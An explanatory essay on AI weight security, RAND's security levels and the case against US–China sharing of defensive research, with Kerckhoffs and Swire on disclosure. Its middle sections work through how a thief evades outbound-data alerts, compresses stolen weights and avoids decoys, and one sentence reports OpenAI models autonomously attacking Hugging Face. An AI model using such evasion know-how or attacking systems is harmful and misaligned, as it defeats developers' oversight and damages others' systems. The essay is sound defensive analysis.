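# Why rival states do not share research on AI model weight security and cyber defense

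## What are AI developers protecting, and from whom?

AI model weight security means preventing anyone from copying a trained AI model without the developer's permission. AI cyber defense means using AI to protect software and computer networks against intruders. Researchers in the United States and China work on both. Many proposals ask the two countries to share research on AI safety, but they usually leave out these two subjects because each country sees the other as one of the attackers it defends against. Whether the countries could still share some of this research depends first on what the developers are protecting and which thieves they can already keep out.

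### What a stolen copy is worth

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Training starts with nearly random numbers and adjusts them, using enormous quantities of text, until the model predicts well. One file, or a set of files, contains the result of all the developer's spending on chips, data and research staff. For a leading model, the weights take up terabytes.

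Producing a model's weights costs far more than using them. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report from the US research organization RAND, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model of that kind cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). At that price, the money that trained GPT-4 would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output. A thief who has the weights avoids the training cost and needs only the model's architecture (the layout of the network), which an expert might infer from the weights, and computers to run the model. A model that fills terabytes cannot run on a laptop, so a lone hacker gains less from it than a state with data centers does.

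The thief also escapes the developer's safeguards. Some are habits that the developer trained into the model, such as refusing to help with a nerve agent. Others are separate programs, called classifiers, which read requests and answers on the developer's servers and block the dangerous ones. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without the classifiers and remove the trained habits with a little further training. The developer can no longer watch what the user does or close the account. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, also lists removable safeguards among the dangers of weight theft. Anthropic's products show how much of the protection can sit outside the weights. The company offers Claude Mythos 5 by invitation only and sells Claude Fable 5 to the public, and the two have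 identical weights, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company document of that name. The public version has broader classifiers.

### Distillation and stolen methods

A competitor can also copy some of a model's abilities without touching the weights. In distillation, it uses ordinary accounts to ask the model a very large number of questions, then trains its own model on the answers. US agencies accused six China-based firms of doing this on an industrial scale, as eSecurity Planet reported in *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The result is an imitation, and the competitor still has to pay for a base model and training. Nevo and colleagues count distillation among the ways to take a model, since their subject includes "mimicry" of weights. But the defenses have little in common,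 because a developer fights distillation by checking customers and limiting what the answers reveal, and fights weight theft by guarding the machines that hold the file.

Developers also protect the methods they use to build models. According to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. An algorithmic insight can be a few lines of pseudocode, and a researcher can reveal it in an overheard phone call, so its loss is harder to detect than terabytes of weights leaving a data center. Stolen weights can be used immediately, whereas a stolen training method improves every later model the thief builds, but only if the thief has chips, data and capable engineers.

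Training methods attract mainly states and large companies, because a criminal group could do little with a training recipe except sell it. With a working model whose safeguards it had removed, the group might do serious harm, so thieves who work for no government are a much greater concern for weights than for methods. The best-known prosecution in the field, of former Google engineer Linwei Ding, concerned files on AI chips and data-center systems, not weights.

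### RAND's scale of attackers and defenses

Developers and policymakers now commonly describe weight security on a five-level scale, SL1 to SL5, from the 2024 RAND report "Securing AI Model Weights". Nevo and colleagues interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and identified 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways to get closer to the weights. Most are everyday computer security problems, such as outdated software, a stolen password, or a second copy of the weights on a less secure machine. An attacker might also bribe an employee, get an accomplice hired, tamper with open-source code that the developer relies on, or pick up signals that leak from the hardware. The most extreme vectors are armed break-in and military takeover. "Securing AI Model Weights" cites real precedents for the vast majority of the 38, and a thief usually needs only one that is undefended.

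*Securing AI Model Weights* sorts attackers into five classes of "operational capacity" (OC) according to the resources available for a single operation, and defines each security level by the class of attacker it should stop.

| Class | Rough size of one operation | Typical attackers | Level that should stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | SL1 |
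| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; also insiders | Crime syndicates, well-resourced terrorist groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, one year, up to $10 million, with state resources | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | SL4 |
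| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | SL5 |

States first appear in the fourth row, OC4. The budget there is only ten times that of OC3, a smaller increase than between OC2 and OC3, but an OC4 operation also has legal cover at home, access to intercepted communications, and people trained in physical and human espionage as well as hacking. Nevo and colleagues judged eight of the 38 attack vectors likely infeasible for the first three classes and feasible for the last two, though their summary gives the figure as about a dozen. The count is approximate because it rests on averaged expert opinion.

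The defenses also change between SL3 and SL4. To reach SL3, a developer cuts the number of people with access to the weights, lets them work only through narrow software interfaces, runs a program against insider threats and keeps two independent layers of security. These are demanding but familiar corporate practices. SL4 also requires protections in hardware. Hardware has to limit how fast data can leave, and confidential computing, which shields data inside the processor while a program uses it, has to protect the weights in use. SL4 requires four independent layers of security and, unlike the lower levels, tells the developer to treat details of the security system itself as sensitive. SL5 calls for eight layers and a storage network with no connection to the outside. "Securing AI Model Weights", the 2024 RAND report that defines these levels, said that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and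 that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies.

The line between SL3 and SL4 separates attackers by capacity rather than nationality. An intelligence service can run a cheap, opportunistic operation that SL2 would stop, and the typical attackers listed for each level are only illustrations. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 and argued over details of SL3, but above that they split on fundamentals. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The knowledge of how to stop criminals is therefore fairly settled, and RAND has published a good deal of it, but even specialists disagree about how to stop states.

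### Where the developers stand in 2026

Anthropic has published enough about its security to place it roughly on RAND's scale. The third of its own AI Safety Levels, ASL-3, covers nearly the same attackers as RAND's third class, OC3. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it described the ASL-3 security measures as protection for weights against non-state attackers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an outside assessment of developers' written policies, quotes the full list of attackers in scope, which includes hacktivists, organized crime, terrorist organizations, corporate spies, employees, and state programs that use broad, untargeted techniques. However, ASL-3 excludes sophisticated insiders, while OC3 includes, for example, a senior member of the research team.

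The same assessment gave Anthropic 10 percent on one criterion, whether each risk threshold has a measurable security threshold, because the company's policy offers only a vague estimate of the resources to spend. The assessment graded documents and did not test whether the security measures work.

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic stated that state attackers with novel chains of exploits remain out of scope, and that no frontier developer, itself included, can currently stop them. The blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, also relays why the company expects defense to get harder. New data centers, at providers of uneven quality, give intruders more places to try to get in. And as developers check customers more strictly and block distillation, theft becomes more attractive by comparison. The company lists ten controls, including caps on outgoing data and a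 rule that two people must approve access to weights. It blacked out its caveats on six of the ten without revealing which six, so even a company that is unusually frank about its limits hides the location of its weak points from the general public, let alone from a foreign government.

SL4 remains a goal. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, rewritten in February (Anthropic, 2026), separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry recommendations name RAND's SL4 and cover insiders, including the chief executive, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 also uses the RAND levels, recommending roughly SL2 for models that could give serious help with biological or cyber attacks and up to SL4 for models that could automate AI research. These targets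 do not show what security either company has in place.

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a draft standard for the top security level, takes OC5 operations as its main adversary and a laboratory close to fully automating AI research as its main use case. Such a laboratory's most valuable model may be one that no customer ever uses. In addition to weights, the standard therefore covers research, software, training inputs that an attacker could poison, and outputs that a competitor could distill.

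### The record of thefts

Bengio and colleagues found no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025, but weights have leaked in other ways. Nevo and colleagues had already counted one case, "and arguably two", in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irretrievably. They meant a Meta language model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in 2024. Meta had given its model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone posted it for anyone to download. Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of an early customer. Both leaks came from people who had received the weights with permission, so they support RAND's warnings about insiders but provide little evidence about hackers.

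Two incidents in 2026 involved leading AI developers. In April, contractors at data-labeling firms exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained a key to several Anthropic models, including the unreleased Claude Mythos Preview. They could use Mythos Preview for about two weeks but did not get any model's weights, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. In July, Hugging Face, a platform where users share AI models, detected an autonomous attack on its systems, and days later OpenAI disclosed that its own models had carried it out, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) recount in *AISN #78*. No confirmed theft of a leading developer's weights appears to have become public since the December 2025 finding.

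This clean record is decent evidence about theft by criminals but almost none about theft by states. Criminals who stole a famous model would probably sell it, post it or demand a ransom, and the theft would come to light. A state would have good reason to run its copy secretly, and the owner might never notice because the original would still be in place. Many of the national security experts whom RAND (2024) consulted said that most of the top-tier state operations they knew of had never become public.

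### Cyber defense research and the two rivals

Weight security protects AI models, while research on AI for cyber defense mostly uses AI to protect other systems. Researchers in cyber defense build tools that find and patch software flaws, and others that detect intruders from network logs. They also harden AI systems against attack, and this work overlaps with weight security.

For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society to rank priorities for the field. The respondents ranked a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI as most important, followed by better ways to share incident reports and threat intelligence among AI companies, industry and government. They want much more sharing, but within a group that excludes hostile states. The paper discloses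 that three of its authors work for Irregular, a company that sells some of the security testing the paper recommends, but that interest hardly explains the top two priorities.

The main state threat to American developers is China, and to Chinese developers it is the United States. Other governments also have capable hackers. RAND cites estimates that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million a year on cyber operations. But the United States and China stand out because they have both large offensive cyber forces and AI companies at or near the frontier. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point to the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose models competed with leading American ones on several benchmarks after training with about a tenth of the computing power.

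The US and Chinese governments each describe themselves as the victim of the other's hacking. RAND interpreted 2023 testimony by FBI director Christopher Wray as implying that China had more than 175,000 hackers. US agencies have since accused a group they call Volt Typhoon of infiltrating American power, water and communications networks on behalf of the Chinese state to prepare for a conflict. Beijing denies this, and a Chinese government cybersecurity center has called the Volt Typhoon story an American fabrication. In April 2025 police in Harbin named three people they described as US National Security Agency (NSA) operatives and sought them over cyberattacks on the Asian Winter Games. That October China's Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of a long intrusion into the National Time Service Center, which keeps China's standard time.

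Outsiders can check few of these charges in detail, but they do not have to take either side's word that the other is capable of such acts. RAND cites leaked documents, published by the Washington Post in 2013, that record 231 offensive cyber operations by US spy agencies in 2011. Security engineers in Beijing and California have equal reason to plan for attackers from the bottom two rows of RAND's table.

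## What would a rival learn from shared defensive research?

If a laboratory in California gave a laboratory in Beijing a training method that makes models less likely to deceive their users, the Chinese models would become more honest, and the Californian laboratory's weights would be no easier to steal. If it instead shared its method for detecting when someone copies weights out of a data center, engineers in Beijing could use it to protect their own weights. But Chinese intelligence officers, whom the method is meant to catch, could also study it to learn what to avoid.

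Most safety research aims to correct faults in a model, which helps everyone who builds similar models. Security research has to account for an attacker who will change tactics after learning how the defender works. If the defender's research partner is that attacker, or answers to the same government as the attacker, sharing the research helps the attacker adapt. This can happen even when the partner is sincere, because a security service can question its own country's researchers when they come home.

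Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, apply this argument to "track II" dialogues, which are unofficial meetings between private citizens of rival countries. They advise participants to share a measure against the spread of dangerous AI only if knowing its details does not make it easier to get around. Rules on which research to publish meet this condition because they still work when outsiders know about them. Guest and Williams suggest that detailed information about how developers secure model weights might not meet it.

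Sharing ordinary safety research also has a downside. Training a model on human ratings of its answers makes it both safer and more useful, so a rival who learns the technique gets a better product. That helps the rival compete, which is a different harm from helping it break in. But researchers may apply a cruder test when they choose topics for dialogue. Oxford Martin School's *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* looked for common ground in more than 40 policy and corporate documents and set aside topics that seemed too sensitive. Excluding topics this way can easily remove a whole field before anyone checks which parts are harmless.

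### What the details give away

Some details describe the attack surface, the points where an attacker could try to enter a system or take data from it. A paper on protecting weights might mention in passing that a large cloud company hosts the copy serving customers, while a small contractor holds an older copy for testing. An intruder who had planned to attack the developer would then have an easier target in the contractor. The blog post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* points out that a company's weights are at most as secure as the providers whose computers hold them.

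A developer can discuss its attack surface without revealing specific weaknesses, as Anthropic did in its May 2025 report on ASL-3. The report lists six routes an attacker might take, including employees' laptops, software suppliers, office break-ins and badly configured cloud services, but the list is so general that any security engineer could have written it. Anthropic also states that it buys hardware only from vetted vendors, without naming them.

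Monitoring practices, such as which events a defender logs, how long it keeps the records and what triggers an alert, are more sensitive. If a rival learned that a laboratory investigates large downloads at night but ignores them during office hours, its hackers would download files during office hours. Anthropic discloses that it collects security logs centrally, generates automatic alerts and uses honeypots, which are decoy files or machines that no honest user has reason to touch. Disclosing that decoys exist helps the defender, because intruders then have to be careful everywhere, but revealing which machines are decoys would let intruders avoid them.

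The most damaging details concern gaps in the defenses, such as known weaknesses, unfunded repairs and failed tests. Suppose a red team, a group hired to test a system by attacking it, gets from a researcher's laptop to the stored weights through an outdated login server, and the company schedules the repair for next year. A document describing this would be extremely useful both to another laboratory with the same server and to a thief. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it was still reducing "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls but did not say where they were, and it redacted the same kind of information from *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*.

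California's lawmakers drew a similar line. SB 53, their law on frontier AI models, requires developers to publish a safety framework. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists the cybersecurity practices that protect unreleased weights from insiders and outsiders among the required contents. But developers may redact the framework to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

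A rival can also learn from a conversation in which nobody describes a defense. Guest and Williams warn that if a participant reveals that a developer has begun testing for a particular dangerous ability, the others may infer that the developer's models could have it. If a delegation talks mostly about AI-enabled cyberattacks, its counterparts may conclude, rightly or wrongly, that it has seen new evidence of them.

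Questions about security can expose an intelligence operation in the same way. When an American engineer asks how to detect tampering in one brand of network switch, listeners will guess that the Americans have found tampering in that brand. If Chinese intelligence did the tampering, it now knows to stop using those switches. A friendly warning can reveal even more. If a US official tells a Chinese developer that a criminal gang is inside its network, the developer will wonder whether American agencies learned this by watching the gang or by getting into the network themselves.

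A capable intelligence service may already have learned much of this by spying, in which case sharing adds less than it seems to. But spies bring back fragments of uncertain quality, and an official document confirms them. This confirmation matters because doubt can restrain an attacker. Guest and Williams note that a state may take bolder hostile actions when it becomes more certain of a rival's military capabilities.

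### A limit on outgoing data

Limits on outbound data show particularly clearly which details matter. A thief working over the network has to move terabytes of weights. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* explains how the company tries to exploit this by restricting how fast data can leave the places where it keeps weights. Security staff can then spot a theft in progress from the unusual traffic and block it.

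The arithmetic is simple. A terabyte is a million megabytes, so at an outbound rate of 1 megabyte a second,

1,000,000 megabytes ÷ 1 megabyte per second = 1,000,000 seconds, or about 11.6 days.

If the thief first compresses the file to a quarter of its size, the transfer takes 2.9 days.

Publishing the idea of limiting bandwidth does a defender very little harm. Anyone who has waited for a large download understands it, and knowing about the limit does not make the file smaller or the connection faster. Publishing also lets other companies copy the defense. Anthropic published the idea and admitted that its controls were still preliminary, but gave no figures.

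Knowing the threshold for an alert would help a rival steal a model's weights. If an alarm sounds when outgoing traffic exceeds 1 megabyte a second, a thief who knows this can send 0.9 megabytes a second and finish a terabyte in about 13 days. A cautious thief who has to guess the threshold might send 0.1 megabytes a second, which takes 116 days. Each extra day gives the defender another chance to find the intruder some other way, such as during a software update. If that chance is 1 percent a day, the cautious thief has about a 31 percent chance of copying the whole file undetected. Knowing the threshold nearly triples that chance, to about 88 percent.

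A rival learns less from a cap that the equipment enforces. If the connection physically cannot carry more than 1 megabyte a second, the thief needs 11.6 days whether or not the figure is public. Such a cap nearly satisfies Kerckhoffs's principle, the rule that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Anthropic has published one precise figure that is similarly harmless to reveal. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* relays ten controls, including a rule that staff with privileged cloud accounts must prove their identity again every hour. An intruder who reads this knows to work quickly, but still loses the stolen session within the hour.

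### How far a thief could compress the weights

A limit on outgoing data is less useful the smaller a thief can make the model's file. Developers often compress a model to a half or a quarter of its size before serving it to customers, and they stop there because it still has to run quickly and well. A thief can compress it further, because the stolen copy can be slow to unpack and damaged by compression as long as some extra training can repair it afterward.

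Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, tested how much this freedom helps. They compressed two small open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, repaired them with further training and compared their scores with the originals' on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns about 25 percent.

The smaller model has 1.5 billion weights, normally stored at 16 bits each. Compressed to 1.15 bits per weight and then repaired, its score fell only from 56.5 to 54.9 percent, while a leading conventional method reduced it to the level of guessing. The repair used a billion tokens of text, roughly 0.01 percent of the model's original training text. Brown and colleagues describe the reduction in bits as 16-fold compression, but it is closer to 14-fold. At 14-fold, the terabyte that took 11.6 days to leave would take about 20 hours.

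The larger model, with 7 billion weights, lost more, dropping from 70.5 to 48.5 percent at about 1.5 bits per weight. At 3 bits, the new method did no better than the conventional one. The larger model received only a twentieth as much repair training, which may account for some of the damage. The paper also suggests that thieves could reach 100-fold compression or more, based on a much larger model from Meta. The researchers could reconstruct that model's weights with little numerical error from a tenth of a bit each, but they did not test whether it could still answer questions. The experiments therefore support compression well beyond fourfold, at least for a small model, but the 100-fold figure remains a conjecture.

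To estimate how compression would affect a real theft, the researchers imagined an intruder who has already reached the weights of a model the size of GPT-4 and has to smuggle them out in ordinary traffic to customers. The theft takes *T* days, which is the compressed file size divided by the amount of data the intruder can hide each day. If the defender has a fixed chance *p* of detecting the theft on any one day, the intruder's chance of finishing is (1 − *p*)^*T*. The researchers set *p* at 0.1 percent and assumed 32-fold compression, which had noticeably reduced the ability of the small model in their experiments.

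Under the paper's most generous assumptions about how much an intruder could hide, a service that produces only text would take about 6,000 days to leak the uncompressed weights, and the thief would almost certainly fail. Compression cuts that to about 190 days and raises the chance of success to 83 percent. If customers also receive an image a day, the thief has far more traffic to hide in, and the time falls from about 118 days to less than four. These estimates are rough, partly because they rest on the assumption that a busier thief is no easier to catch and ignore the computing work of compression, which a defender might notice.

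Brown and colleagues also tried three defenses. They first trained a model so that its weights were harder to compress, but this raised the thief's costs by only 3 to 10 percent. They then considered changing the weights regularly without altering the model's behavior, so that pieces stolen on different days would not fit together. An attacker can largely undo these changes with standard mathematics, so this defense is too weak to use alone.

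The most promising defense was a forensic watermark, a hidden signature in the weights that records when and where a particular copy was used. Adding one took a tenth of a second. The researchers could still read it perfectly after further training, but they did not test it against a thief trying to remove it. A watermark also does not prevent theft, although it could show an owner which data center the weights came from.

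The researchers worked on public models and described no company's servers, so their paper exposed nobody's defenses. It did give thieves an idea, and Brown and colleagues acknowledge that the work is dual-use. But a developer that had assumed fourfold compression can now lower its limits without announcing the new ones. A developer can likewise publish the watermarking technique and keep secret which weights carry the mark.

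### Four risks of research with a rival

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) offers a more general way to sort research topics. The paper, whose 22 co-authors include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, identifies four risks. Joint work could advance the most capable AI everywhere, help the rival more than the country that shares, or expose sensitive information about other strategic technology. It could also give the rival an opportunity to do harm, for instance by planting a backdoor, a hidden way in, in something the partners build together.

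They then judged four areas of research against these risks. Verification covers ways to check claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power went into training it. Protocols are written standards and good practices. Infrastructure includes shared computers and software for safety research. Evaluations test what a model can do and how safe it is.

| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival more | Exposes sensitive information | Gives an opportunity for harm |
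|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

The ratings are informed opinions, since nobody has measured these risks. Protocols were rated best because they mostly record what both sides already know. Verification was rated nearly as well because the partners can agree in advance which facts to check. Bucknall and colleagues compare it with the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries flew over one another's territory with sensors of an agreed resolution. But verification can still reveal too much. An inspector counting chips at a data center may also see what security systems protect it.

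Infrastructure did worse because the same computers can serve safety research or weapons research, and because a partner could tamper with them. Evaluations pose a problem because testers try to get the best performance out of a model, and their methods also work outside the test. Telling a model to "think step by step", for example, improved its results on many tasks. Tests of a model's skill at hacking or weapons design also require specialist knowledge that governments guard. Bucknall and colleagues conclude only that cooperation on infrastructure and evaluations is harder, not that rivals should avoid it.

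### Weight security and cyber defense against the same risks

The paper does not rate weight security or cyber defense as separate areas. It states that each company's specific measures for protecting weights "must remain confidential", but that there is room for shared technical standards. It also warns that estimating the danger AI-enabled hacking poses to a country's digital infrastructure could require detailed knowledge of that infrastructure. The rest of this discussion applies the paper's four risks to the two fields, and its judgments go beyond what Bucknall and colleagues concluded.

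Sharing research on weight security would do little to advance AI in any country, because protecting a model from theft does not make it more capable. Sharing cyber defense research is riskier, because a model that learns to find software flaws in order to repair them could also help attackers find them.

The risk of helping the rival more is larger than it looks for weight security, because a disclosure could contribute to a successful theft. A leaked evaluation technique might improve a rival's model slightly, whereas stolen weights are the finished model. Even a small increase in the chance of theft is therefore expensive. If a disclosure raises that chance by one percentage point, and the weights cost $200 million to train, the thief's expected saving is $2 million, before any military or commercial advantage. No single failure in the paper's four areas would cause so large a loss.

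The two fields differ most from the areas in the table on sensitive information. Partners in verification can usually withhold their secrets and still have a useful project, but in weight security the secrets are often the useful part. Guest and Williams recommend that developers exchange lessons from implementing good practices. This is sensible for safety testing, but in weight security those lessons would largely be about what went wrong and what remains unrepaired. General findings, such as the compression results, deserve the paper's "minimal" rating, but the details of a working system deserve a rating worse than "moderate", the most severe in its table.

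In cyber defense, sharing a new method for spotting intruders in network logs reveals little, but the logs needed to test it record which machines a network contains and which events its owner monitors. Researchers could share the method and test it on artificial data instead, though they would then know less about how well it works on a real network.

A backdoor would be especially valuable in software that guards weights. For verification tools, Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the code in public and paying outsiders to find hidden flaws. This could also work for a general security tool, as long as each country checks and installs the code without the other's help. Joint testing on a real network is much riskier, because the visiting team would need access to a system that its government might want to break into.

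The views of people who have negotiated with China fit this pattern, though the evidence is thin. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel asked seven former US officials to rate twelve topics for government talks on AI. They gave only two a better than even chance of productive dialogue. One was nuclear risk, and the other was using new AI models to repair flaws in open-source software, whose code both countries can already read.

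## Should a good defense survive being known to the enemy?

Cryptographers have long argued that a defense that stops working once the enemy understands it was always weak, and that its owner should repair it instead of hiding it. This is right about encryption but less convincing about a laboratory's other defenses, many of which work quite differently. If it held for all of them, a well-protected laboratory in California could show engineers in Beijing how its security works and lose nothing.

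### Kerckhoffs and Shannon

In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for a cipher that a whole army could use. It had to be unbreakable in practice, work over the telegraph, need only one person to carry and operate it, and be easy to use. Its key had to be easy to remember and change. The system also had to work without secrecy, so that the army would suffer no harm if the enemy captured it.

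Kerckhoffs used "secrecy" to mean hiding the equipment, such as tables, code dictionaries and machines. The key would still stay secret. The French army then used a code dictionary, and he pointed out that if many officers carried copies, the army might lose one in any engagement, even if every officer was honest. The need for secrecy effectively limited the code to commanders in chief, which made it less useful. Kerckhoffs wanted the war ministry to choose a system that military schools could teach openly and that neighboring countries could copy if they liked. He added that officers who had studied codebreaking would make fewer of the blunders that give away a key.

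He also told a story about how much insiders overrate their own codes. During the war between Russia and Turkey, a coded dispatch reached the ministry on a Sunday, when the head of the code office was away. The minister asked his son, an officer, to try reading it without the key, and the son managed it in a few hours.

The American mathematician Claude Shannon built the same idea into his theory in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), assuming that "the enemy knows the system being used". He gave two replies to the objection that this is unrealistic. First, he argued that a secret choice of system is effectively a small part of the key. Hiding which of three ciphers an army uses at most triples the possibilities the enemy has to consider, whereas adding one random letter to the key multiplies them by 26. Second, he argued that the assumption is safe because it is pessimistic,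 and that it eventually comes true because the enemy will find out which system is used.

Shannon excluded "concealment systems" such as invisible ink, which hide the existence of a message from the enemy, from his theory of secrecy because he considered them mainly a psychological problem. A laboratory's decoys and silent alarms are more like invisible ink than a cipher, so his maxim does not settle whether a defender should reveal them.

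### Why open review strengthened encryption

Anyone can design a cipher that they cannot break themselves. Publishing it lets other people try, and cryptographers trust a cipher mainly because many capable people have attacked it and failed. The American law professor Peter Swire explains in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001) that RSA, a widely used encryption method, earned its reputation this way. RSA's inventors published the whole method, and each user hides only a private key.

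In 2022 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) called for new digital signature methods that quantum computers could not break. One candidate, HAWK, survived two rounds of review by human experts over two years. Claude Mythos Preview then found an improved attack on it, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*. Because the design was public, the weakness came to light while NIST was still considering HAWK. But the human reviewers had missed it, so surviving open review is good evidence that a design is strong, not proof.

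Making a cipher's design public does little harm to its users because the key, the part they keep secret, is small and easy to replace. If a key leaks, a computer can generate a new one in a fraction of a second, although the owner cannot take back messages that a thief has already read. Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs’ Principle*, extends this reasoning to every security system, arguing that each secret is a possible point of failure, so a system should have few secrets and its owner should be able to replace them easily.

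### Which of a laboratory's defenses survive disclosure?

An AI laboratory cannot quickly replace its staff, buildings or suppliers, but Petitcolas's rule still suggests a practical way to sort its defenses. For each defense, the laboratory can ask what an intruder who had read a complete and accurate description of it would still lack, and how long it would take to change what the description revealed.

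| Defense | What the intruder still lacks | What it would take to recover |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption of stored weights | The key | Nothing, unless the key leaks too |
| Hardware attestation | The signing key inside the chip | Nothing, unless someone extracts the key |
| Two-person approval | A second corrupt or deceived employee | Nothing, unless the approvers' names leak |
| Alert thresholds | Very little | New thresholds, and time to deal with false alarms |
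| Decoys | Very little | Moving the decoys |
| Insider-threat indicators | Very little | New research into how disloyal employees behave |
| Unpatched flaws | Very little | A repair, which may take months |

Hardware attestation lets a computer prove which software it is running. When the machine starts, a chip computes a fingerprint of the software and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in. Another server checks the signature and releases the key that decrypts the model weights only if the fingerprint belongs to approved software. An intruder who knows how this works still cannot forge the signature without the built-in key. But that key is harder to replace than an ordinary one, and if someone with physical access extracts it from the chip, the laboratory may have to replace the hardware.

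Two-person approval still works when the enemy knows about it. Suppose a foreign agency could corrupt one in every 100 employees who have access to the weights. If one employee can release them, the chance that a randomly chosen employee will cooperate is 1 in 100. If two employees must agree, and their loyalties are independent, the chance that both will cooperate is 1 in 10,000. Publishing the rule does not change these odds, but publishing the approvers' names does, because the agency can then spend all its effort on those few people.

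Decoys work mainly because intruders don't know which servers are decoys. Suppose a laboratory has 20 servers, including five decoys that raise an alarm when anyone opens them. An intruder who has to search four servers at random before finding the weights has about a 28 percent chance of avoiding every decoy. With a list of the decoys, the chance is 100 percent. The laboratory could move its decoys after a leak, but it would have more trouble replacing its insider-threat indicators, such as an employee opening other teams' files or copying large amounts of data shortly before resigning. Those indicators reflect how thieves tend to behave, so security staff cannot quickly come up with new ones.

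Disclosure does the most harm when a flaw is unpatched, and there is some evidence of this harm from real attacks. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared software flaws disclosed in full with those disclosed in a limited way. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more targets, and raised the risk of a first attack. The flaws that people choose to disclose in full may differ from the others, which could explain part of the result, but the direction is as expected. Once users have installed a patch, this reason for secrecy disappears.

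### Swire's model of disclosure

Swire, who had been the Clinton administration's chief counselor for privacy, wanted to explain why computer security experts said there is no security through obscurity, while military officers said that loose lips sink ships. In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), he argued that the answer depends on how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. These two variables give four cases, and the table adds examples from an AI laboratory.

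| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain: the address of a well-known data center | Open source: the code of an encryption library |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military: a list of which servers are decoys | Information sharing: a new flaw in software that thousands of companies use |

The security writer Adam Shostack noted in *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) that Swire's model has no numbers, only "high" and "low". But Swire did explain in his 2001 draft that the usefulness of secrecy depends on whether attackers are trying for the first time or repeatedly, how much they learn from each attempt, and how well they can pass on what they learn.

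His favorite example is a pit covered with leaves. It may catch the first trespasser, but anyone who sees the fall will walk around it. In a computer version, a program has 12 possible ways in, and the designer has set traps on 11 of them that make the program freeze permanently. A hacker with only one copy who chooses at random has an 11 in 12 chance of failing. A hacker who can get more copies can keep trying new ways in, needs 6.5 attempts on average and never more than 12, and can then tell everyone else which way works.

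Theft of model weights can resemble either situation. An intruder who spends months getting into a laboratory's network and then opens a decoy file may lose that access at once, and the laboratory will investigate how the intruder got in and close the route. This is close to a first-time attack, so secrecy about the decoys is valuable. A public login page is different, because hackers can test it all day and lose almost nothing when an attempt fails. Swire cited a US military report of more than 10,000 attacks a month on its computers in 2001. Hackers will soon discover how a login page works, so a laboratory can't rely on keeping that secret.

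A defender can also make a repeated attack more like a first attempt by changing hidden defenses at unpredictable times. A laboratory could move its decoys and vary its alert thresholds, so that a rival who learned last month's settings would know little about this month's. But this takes continual work, and it is no use for buildings or suppliers.

Swire distinguishes pits from hidden cameras. Attackers learn about a pit when someone falls in, whereas a camera can record a hundred burglars without any of them noticing. In a comment on Shostack's blog, he called surveillance the one clear case for secrecy. Alarms on outgoing data can resemble either one. If the system cuts the connection as soon as traffic passes a limit, a thief can find the limit by sending harmless files. A silent alert to an analyst keeps the limit secret for longer, but some of the weights may leave before the analyst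 reacts.

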